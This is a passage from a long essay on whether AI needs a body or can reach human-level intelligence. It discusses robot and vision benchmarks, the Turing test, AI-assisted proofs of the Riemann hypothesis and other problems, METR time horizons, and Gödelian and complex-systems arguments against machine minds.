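It succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks, which were playing a checkmate on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf, making pour-over coffee, watering plants, loading a dishwasher, and loading a washing machine. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The nine models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

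Grasping was a persistent weakness. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model managed to move the box, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In an extra test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although their instructions described it as fragile.

These results partly fit Moravec's paradox, since the models could work out a sum more easily than pick up a plate. The perfect scores for walking are weak evidence against it, because the language models only had to choose a route. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, which is the part of walking that a one-year-old finds hard.

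Some failures may come from the software that connects a model to a robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes.

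General AI models and specialised robot models have different strengths. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines a set of 42 simulated tasks on which the earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones. The best specialised models were better at precise movement and worse at tasks that depended on meaning, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that Astra also had to pause for seconds before each movement, which makes it too slow for most robot work.

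Other machines can already do some of the chores that the language models failed at. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a wheeled household robot that served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan and could load a dishwasher. The demonstration shows that loading a dishwasher does not require a human body, though not how often the robot would succeed in an ordinary kitchen.

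### Simple questions about pictures

Models also make mistakes on tasks that involve no movement. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

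The researchers collected embarrassing AI errors that people had posted on social media and used them to identify basic abilities to test. They then wrote new questions, each of which had to test a single ability, be easy to explain and solve without special knowledge, and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get each question wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam groups the questions into families of four close variants.

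The five best models could solve these problems, but not every time. They answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because this is a share of errors rather than an error rate, it depends partly on how many questions involved pictures. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with vision than with text. Misreading the picture at the start would explain this, since thinking longer about the wrong number of mugs does not correct the count.

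The exam exaggerates the gap between people and models because its authors chose questions that people find easy and that some model had failed. Similarly, an exam made up entirely of optical illusions would understate how well people see. A question could also get into the exam because a model failed it once by chance, and that model would probably do better on it the next time even if it hadn't improved. This may explain some of the "significant progress" over six months that Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions. The exam is good evidence that such failures still happen, but not of how often they happen in ordinary use.

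AI models can score far lower on vision tasks that require looking over a picture repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presented 85 problems of this kind, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the model scores are out of date.

### Missing bodies, missing data or unreliable vision

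For household chores, a lack of data seems to be the largest problem, since Figure's robot improved about sixfold when its network first learned from data on human behaviour. For simple questions about pictures, the main problem is unreliable vision. There is weaker evidence that lacking a body causes either problem. The language models had a simulated body and still could not load the washing machine. Someone who believes that intelligence needs a body could reply that the models should have had a body while they were learning, as the kittens in Held and Hein's experiment did.

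The humanoid test could help separate these explanations, because the simulator tracks the exact position of every object. Researchers could give a model the position and angle of each dish instead of making it work them out from pictures. If it then loaded the dishwasher reliably, poor vision would have been the main obstacle. If it still dropped the dishes, researchers could try better controls, and then train it on many recordings of successful grasps. A large improvement from the recordings would point to missing data.

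Researchers could test whether AI needs a body by training two copies of a model. One would learn by controlling a robot, and the other would learn from recordings of all the robot's sensor data and movements. If the first copy did better on new tasks, researchers could give the second many more recordings. If the second caught up, acting was only a convenient way to collect data; otherwise, acting gave the first copy something that recordings could not. Repeating the experiment with a simulated robot would show whether the body has to be physical.

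## How AI systems without bodies perform at intellectual work

If human-level intellect requires a human body or an evolved brain, systems with neither should fail at some intellectual tasks however well engineers train them. Conversation, mathematics and long software projects are good tests of this because poor physical dexterity could not explain a failure at them.

### Conversation

In a March 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was which. The judges were students and paid participants from an online panel.

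GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without these instructions, it passed for the human only 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns people's statements into questions, did so 23% of the time.

If the judges had been unable to tell the model from a person, they would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about 50% of the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were wrong more often than if they had guessed, perhaps because they had a mistaken idea of how a machine talks. The instructions changed the model's manner but not its knowledge, so the test mainly measured impersonation. It did not check whether the model's statements were true, or whether it could follow a long argument or remember the judge a week later. The result shows that a system can hold a convincing five-minute chat without a body, but ELIZA's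 score suggests that this standard is not very demanding.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test because a charming manner does not help. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859.

It concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes appear irregularly, but a formula estimates how many there are below any limit. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates the number by only about 38,000. Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to the zeta function, which begins as the sum

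ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all those other points lie on one vertical line, where the real part of *s* is ½. Each of them adds a kind of wave to the error in the prime count, and a point to the right of the line would add a bigger wave. If they are all on the line, the error in the count up to *x* cannot grow much faster than the square root of *x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion.

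Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain ideas, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he does not yet understand the whole proof. As Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out, it is unclear exactly who did what, because he has not published his prompts or the amount of computing he used.

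Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, rather than as an ordinary written proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean proof must contain an exact statement of the theorem and every step. For example, a proof that two even numbers have an even sum has to define "even" as "twice some whole number", write the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, and justify rewriting 2*m* + 2*n* as 2(*m* + *n*). A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's axioms or from something already accepted, so it rejects unproved steps that a human referee might accept as "clearly" true.

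A checked proof could still mislead people if the kernel had a bug, the code contained a hidden assumption, or the theorem in the code was not really the Riemann hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks against all three. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explained why the statements in the code mean what mathematicians take them to mean, and searched every file for unproved assumptions. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the theorems. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two other checkers come with formal proofs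 that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Six kernels accepted the short version. Writing explanations for people is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove, and Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation that omits the proof of one necessary bound. Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true, but few if any could yet explain the whole argument at a blackboard.

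Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days, so the proof is evidence of what a person and a bodiless system can do together. People may also be able to solve the problem without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

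### Proofs with less human guidance

Other results in 2026 needed less help from people. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, when asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic confirmed the argument.

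In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker. In December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, roughly as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. Claude constructed a transformation that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

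Companies usually announce only the problems their models solve, but a success rate can be estimated for OpenAI's large release of results in October. The release contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model was given about 4,000 unsolved problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which makes the success rate about 9%. That would be a remarkable record for any mathematician, and the people who wrote the prompts contributed little to it.

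### Tasks that take people days

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's method amounts to fitting a curve of this form to each model's results:

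chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model may finish a 16-hour task in minutes.

The longest time horizon for an AI model was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually do at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

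The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested. But people differ a lot in how long they take on the same task, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The same proportional increase in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30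 minutes to 5 hours.

Models do much worse on real company work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do.

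That goes too far, because the two measurements differ in more than realism. METR's testers came to each task fresh, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project and would presumably finish sooner. A task that counts as ten hours for METR might count as two at OpenAI. Still, part of the gap is probably real. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that benchmark tasks are well defined, while in a real job it may be unclear what needs doing. Developers can also train models most easily on work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

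### Learning, initiative and reliability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks this unevenness is fundamental. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she uses the title phrase to describe systems that do very well on some problems but fail on others that people would consider similar. She argues that people learn by exploring the world with their bodies, out of curiosity and with concern for the consequences, and that LLMs have none of this. Her examples of failure date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. But people still have clear advantages in retaining what they learn, choosing problems and working reliably.

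An LLM's weights normally stay fixed in use, so an agent that loses its saved notes is no better at the job than on its first day. The case of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, suggests that a system with this limitation can still be quite intelligent. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test. He had a body and an evolved brain, so having both does not guarantee lasting learning. But he could still improve at new skills, such as tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Current LLM agents don't improve even in this way unless engineers retrain them. This matters more for an employee, who is expected to get better over several years, than for someone solving a single problem.

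People chose all the mathematical problems described above, but a model can show some initiative by changing direction within an assignment. In August, Claude found a different result from the one it was asked for and offered to write it up. A timer could also easily start an agent every morning with an instruction to find something worth doing, but choosing a worthwhile problem is harder. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that a model can choose worthwhile problems, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that it was worth solving.

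Mitchell illustrates AI models' unreliability with a word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are small. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like the kiwis' size made models much less accurate. Those models are now obsolete, but even the best models on Humanity's First Exam could not get its easy questions right every time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents likewise produce research work that looks finished but needs substantial correction.

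Unreliability does much less harm in mathematics, where a proof checker can catch the errors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify any correct proof. Business plans have no such checker, so someone has to read all 300 and may still choose a bad one. This helps explain why models can settle famous conjectures even though people still have to check the models' routine work.

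This evidence does not clearly show that AI systems fall short because they lack bodies. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, although the agents still had no bodies. Better training has closed some of the gap, though it may not close all of it.

### Learning from people who had bodies

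The invariant subspace result and METR's coding tasks show that a thinker doesn't need a body to do research mathematics or software work that takes people several hours. A body may still be needed for tasks that bodiless systems do badly. The results also don't show that the models think as people do. Most of the first Riemann proof turned out to be unnecessary, which suggests that Claude builds arguments rather differently from a mathematician.

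Someone who believes bodies matter can point out that the models learned from what embodied people wrote. But this replaces the claim that a thinker must have a body with the claim that somebody must have had one at some point. Similarly, somebody had to go to Antarctica, but geographers can learn about it from explorers' reports without going there.

In at least one field, a machine did not need to learn from people's experience either. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to study. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, which makes it much easier to learn this way than medicine or law. Mathematics lies in between, because a proof checker can verify a proof but cannot judge whether a theorem is interesting. The models that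 produced the 2026 proofs had learned from human writing, so their success does not show whether a system could have reached the same results without it.

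## The argument from Gödel's theorem

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some philosophers and scientists have nevertheless argued that a theorem published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931 implies that no machine can have all the abilities of a human mathematician. If they are right, the limit applies to every computer program, so neither a body nor better training would remove it.

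### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- F is rule-based, so a computer could check whether something is a proof in F.
- F can express and prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

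The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that every such system has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel's proof turns statements into numbers. If the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, the formula "0 = 0" gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Proofs get numbers in a similar way, so a claim about what F can prove becomes an arithmetical claim that F can express. Gödel constructed a sentence, G, which means that no number codes a proof in F of the formula numbered *g*. He arranged for *g* to be the number of G, so G is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

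Suppose F did prove G. Some number would then code the proof, and F could confirm this by calculation, thereby proving G's negation as well. A consistent F cannot prove both, so if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. A consistent F could still wrongly prove that G is false, so Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency to rule this out. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that does not need the extra assumption.

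F can carry out most of this reasoning too. It can prove "if F is consistent, then G is true". If it could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Turing's reply and Lucas's argument

Turing called the argument from this kind of limit the mathematical objection. In his game, an interrogator could describe a machine and ask whether it would ever answer "yes" to any question. The machine being questioned will answer wrongly or not at all if the described machine is related to it in a certain way. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. A person who outwits one machine this way also has not outwitted all machines at once. Today in Science History's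 *Alan M. Turing Quotes* includes his remark from a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought the objection was stronger than Turing allowed. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
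2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.

Therefore, no machine can do everything a human mind can do, and no human mind is a machine.

Lucas answered Turing by comparing the dispute to a game. Someone who believes that minds are machines has to name a particular machine that can do everything a mind can, and Lucas then looks for a sentence it cannot prove. An engineer can add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with its own unprovable sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically has a sentence it cannot prove, because it adds them according to a finite rule.

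Lucas allowed that a very complicated artifact might begin to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine, because nobody could explain its behaviour from the workings of its parts. This exception does not cover an LLM on a digital computer, since each step follows from its program, its input and perhaps some random numbers.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

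The third premise is the weakest. Gödel's proof establishes that G is true if F is consistent, so a person has to know that F is consistent to assert G unconditionally. For an arbitrary machine, a person can prove only the conditional statement, which the machine can also prove. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument.

People have good reasons to think that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas's argument requires them to recognise consistency in any system that might describe a mind. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) gives the example of ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018. The 2026 proof, made with a great deal of help from a machine, has settled that case, but it does not provide a method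 for every system. No computer program can recognise consistency in every case, so assuming that people can means assuming that they are not computers, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

A program may also be too complicated for anyone to judge. Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, imagines a program that simulates a mathematician and fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. People could read every line and still not know whether it would produce only correct proofs. LLMs are now a real example, because engineers can print out all of a model's weights without learning whether it will ever assert a falsehood.

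Hans Moravec parodied the argument with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Other people can believe it without making a mistake, but Roger Penrose cannot, and nobody would conclude that he is less intelligent than they are. Penrose (1996) called such sentences a travesty of his argument. He has a point, since Gödel's sentence is about numbers and not anyone's beliefs. The parody still shows that being unable to assert a particular truth need not be a sign of lower intelligence.

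### People and machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them. He thought an inconsistent machine could assert anything, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

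This reply assumes that a machine draws every conclusion that follows from what it accepts. An LLM may write on one page that a bridge opened in 1931 and on the next that it opened in 1932, but it does not go on to assert every other statement as well. So a machine can be inconsistent and still useful, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on what an inconsistent machine can assert.

A machine can also correct itself. Putnam points out that a program that simulates real mathematicians would have to be able to change its mind, and that the usual form of Gödel's theorem does not cover such programs. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the theorem to some of them. But to outdo a self-correcting machine, a person would have to know that the statements it never withdraws will be consistent, which is even harder to establish than the consistency of a fixed list of axioms.

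*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) suggests that fallibility also plays a role in choosing which assumptions to work from, which is part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians make this choice without a precise set of rules and sometimes choose badly. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a machine could not do the same.

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes. His argument concerns an ideal, which is everything people could in principle prove if they corrected all their errors. He thinks this ideal is beyond computation and asks how mathematicians could strive towards it if they were merely computers.

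A program can get closer to an ideal that no program can reach. For example, no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But a simple program can run the others one step at a time and report each one that stops, so its list of correct answers keeps growing. Real mathematicians might similarly be computers that prove more and more theorems without ever being able to prove everything.

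### Penrose's two versions

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, defended a more careful version of Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths using a procedure that they could know to be sound (that is, to prove only true statements). Chalmers accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). The conclusion leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound procedure but cannot know that it is sound.

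Penrose considered this very unlikely. He argued that if people could examine the procedure, they would see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, because mathematicians would not rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replied that the procedure might be a simulation of a whole brain and look nothing like a list of axioms and rules. Any such program can be converted into a formal system, but the rules of that system might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

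Penrose answered that even if a mathematical robot were too complicated to understand, its builders would know the methods they had used to create it. Engineers do know in detail how they train LLMs, but this is not enough for them to know that all of a model's statements will be true.

The 1994 book also contains a new argument, which most reviewers overlooked. Suppose Ann is an ideal mathematician and F is a formal system. In Chalmers's simplified form, the argument is roughly this:

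1. Ann assumes that she is F, meaning that F captures everything she could ever prove.
2. She knows that she is sound, so on this assumption F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra statement "Ann is F".
3. She can therefore see, on this assumption, that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But on this assumption, F′ captures everything that Ann can see.

The assumption leads to a contradiction, so Ann is not F. The same reasoning works for any other system, so no formal system captures her abilities.

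Ann now only has to trust herself, which avoids the main difficulty with the earlier arguments, that she had to judge whether F is sound. Chalmers objects to this trust, because a reasoner who is certain of her own consistency can contradict herself even if she is not a machine. Let H be the sentence "Ann does not believe H". If Ann believed H, she would notice this and conclude that H was false, so she would be inconsistent. She can therefore see that if she is consistent, she does not believe H, and H is true. If she is also certain that she is consistent, she will believe H and so contradict herself. No step assumes that Ann is a computer, so Penrose was wrong to blame that assumption for the contradiction in his argument.

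Penrose replied that Chalmers's contradiction disappears if Ann's conclusions are limited to statements that a particular computation will never stop. This limit allows Gödel's sentence, which can be put in that form, but excludes "Ann does not believe H". The reply answers the contradiction about H well, but Ann's reasoning still depends on statements such as "Ann is F" and "F′ is sound", which the limit also excludes. Penrose's argument therefore needs reliable rules for reasoning about truth and proof in general.

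Logicians have since tried to supply such rules. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, developed a natural set and proved that Penrose's argument is invalid under it. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological.

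Some critics of these arguments also doubt that the mind is a computer. The logician Solomon Feferman considered that view extremely implausible, but wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that Penrose's reasoning did nothing to strengthen his conviction. He found several technical errors in Penrose's book, but did not think they undermined its conclusions. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by Lucas or Penrose, but disagree about what is wrong with the arguments.

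### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. He was thinking, roughly, of questions about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose that some formal system proves exactly what an ideal human mind could prove, and that everything it proves is true. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. The ideal mind cannot prove the statement either, and cannot disprove it because the statement is true, so no human could ever settle it. If instead no formal system matches the ideal mind, then the mind surpasses every machine.

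Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. He did not think he had proved that the mind surpasses every machine, but he hoped a proof would become possible once logicians resolved paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

His disjunction leaves the question open because nothing in it rules out unsolvable problems. Koellner describes a formal theory of proof, truth and an ideal mind in which Gödel's disjunction is provable. Within that theory, William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson proved two results that Lucas's argument runs together:

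- There cannot be a particular machine that the ideal mind knows itself to be.
- The ideal mind could be a machine, and could even know that it is one, provided it does not know which.

Someone can likewise know that one of a thousand sealed envelopes contains her name without knowing which one. Koellner thinks confusing these two claims may have misled Lucas and Penrose.

The ideal mind in this theory also has little in common with real people. It knows every truth of basic logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. A real mathematician proves only a limited number of theorems in a lifetime. Even if Gödel was right about the ideal mind, a machine might still prove as many theorems as any real mathematician.

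### From logic to the brain

Penrose believed that the mind has a scientific explanation. Since he thought mathematical understanding was not computable, he concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate.

Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce it all. Penrose answered that by the same reasoning no finite set of observations could support a theory in physics. He added that a look-up table, like the one in Maudlin's objection to Chen and colleagues, would need exponentially more memory than a person has. This point about memory is a fair objection to a look-up table, but not to a program that computes its answers.

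Quantum mechanics alone does not supply what Penrose needs, because ordinary computers can simulate its known equations, although often very slowly. He therefore relies on a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity and would not be computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the process takes place in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. In their account, the proteins enter a superposition, a quantum combination of several arrangements, until gravity makes them settle into one after a time of about

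t ≈ ħ/E

Here *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the arrangements, and ħ is a very small constant from quantum physics. The larger the difference, the sooner they settle. Penrose and Hameroff linked this process to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which would require a superposition to last about 25 milliseconds.

The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and wet, so surrounding molecules and charged particles quickly destroy a superposition's useful quantum effects, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a firing nerve cell. Nerve cells work on timescales of roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. To last 25 milliseconds, a superposition would have to survive about 250 billion times longer than Tegmark calculated for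 microtubules.

In 2002 Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had considered a different kind of superposition from theirs. They calculated that theirs would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short by a factor of 250 to 2,500. They suggested that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might extend this to 10–100 milliseconds. That would be long enough, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how well the microtubules are shielded, not on measurements in a living brain.

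Even a long-lasting superposition would not show that the brain does something non-computable. Quantum computers also use superpositions, and an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve any problem that they can. Penrose's proposal also depends on a theory of gravity that he acknowledges nobody has discovered. If someone did discover it, engineers might be able to build a device that used the same process he attributes to the brain. His proposal is therefore an argument against human-level intelligence on digital computers, but not necessarily against every artificial mind.

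### What the proofs of 2026 change

The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the logical argument. Lucas never said that machines could not prove famous theorems, and he expected them to outdo people in many ways. Gödel's theorem also clearly applies to the proof checker Lean. If Lean's rules are consistent, no proof that follows them can prove that they are.

However, the AI model that writes the proofs does not have to stay within those rules. It can give informal reasons for trusting them, or use a stronger system to prove them consistent. A mathematician can do the same, and both then face the question of whether the stronger system is consistent.

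The results remove a practical contrast between human insight and mechanical search. Feferman wrote that mathematicians find proofs by combining heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by generating every possible proof, and he thought that machines could not share the understanding this requires. But Claude found its part of the Riemann proof by developing arguments, as mathematicians do. It could not have checked every possible proof, because there are far too many.

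The results also weaken one of Penrose's supporting arguments. Penrose said that advanced mathematics had not helped our ancestors survive, so it was hard to see how natural selection could have produced a sophisticated mathematical algorithm. He found it just as hard to see how AI researchers could build one. Training has since produced programs that do research mathematics, without anyone writing their methods by hand. Penrose also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold the kind of fluent, intelligent-sounding dialogue he had invented for his book, but LLMs now hold such conversations every day.

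Penrose could reply that these models got their insight from the people whose writing they learned from. But if a program can learn enough from that writing to solve problems those people had not solved, it is no longer clear what the program cannot do in practice, even if human insight is not computable. Someone who accepts all the premises of the Gödel argument can still insist that an ideal mathematician could prove something the program never will. The 2026 proofs give no direct reason to reject those premises. The strongest objection to the premises is still that people cannot be certain of their own consistency.

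## Arguments that human cognition cannot be computed or learned by machine

Even if Gödel's theorem sets no limit on machines, human thinking might be too complicated for anyone to model, or too hard for a machine to learn from examples. A machine might also be unable to tell which facts matter in a situation nobody has described to it in advance. These claims concern what people do, rather than what an ideal mathematician could prove.

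### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into steps, which are roughly these:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
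2. Engineers can build something equally intelligent only by making software that emulates this system.
3. Such software needs a mathematical model that accurately predicts what the system will do.
4. No mathematical model can do this for a complex system.

Therefore, nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

"Complex" means more than complicated here. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind:

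- The system gains, loses and changes its parts.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act in it at once.
- Averages over its possible states do not predict its course.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

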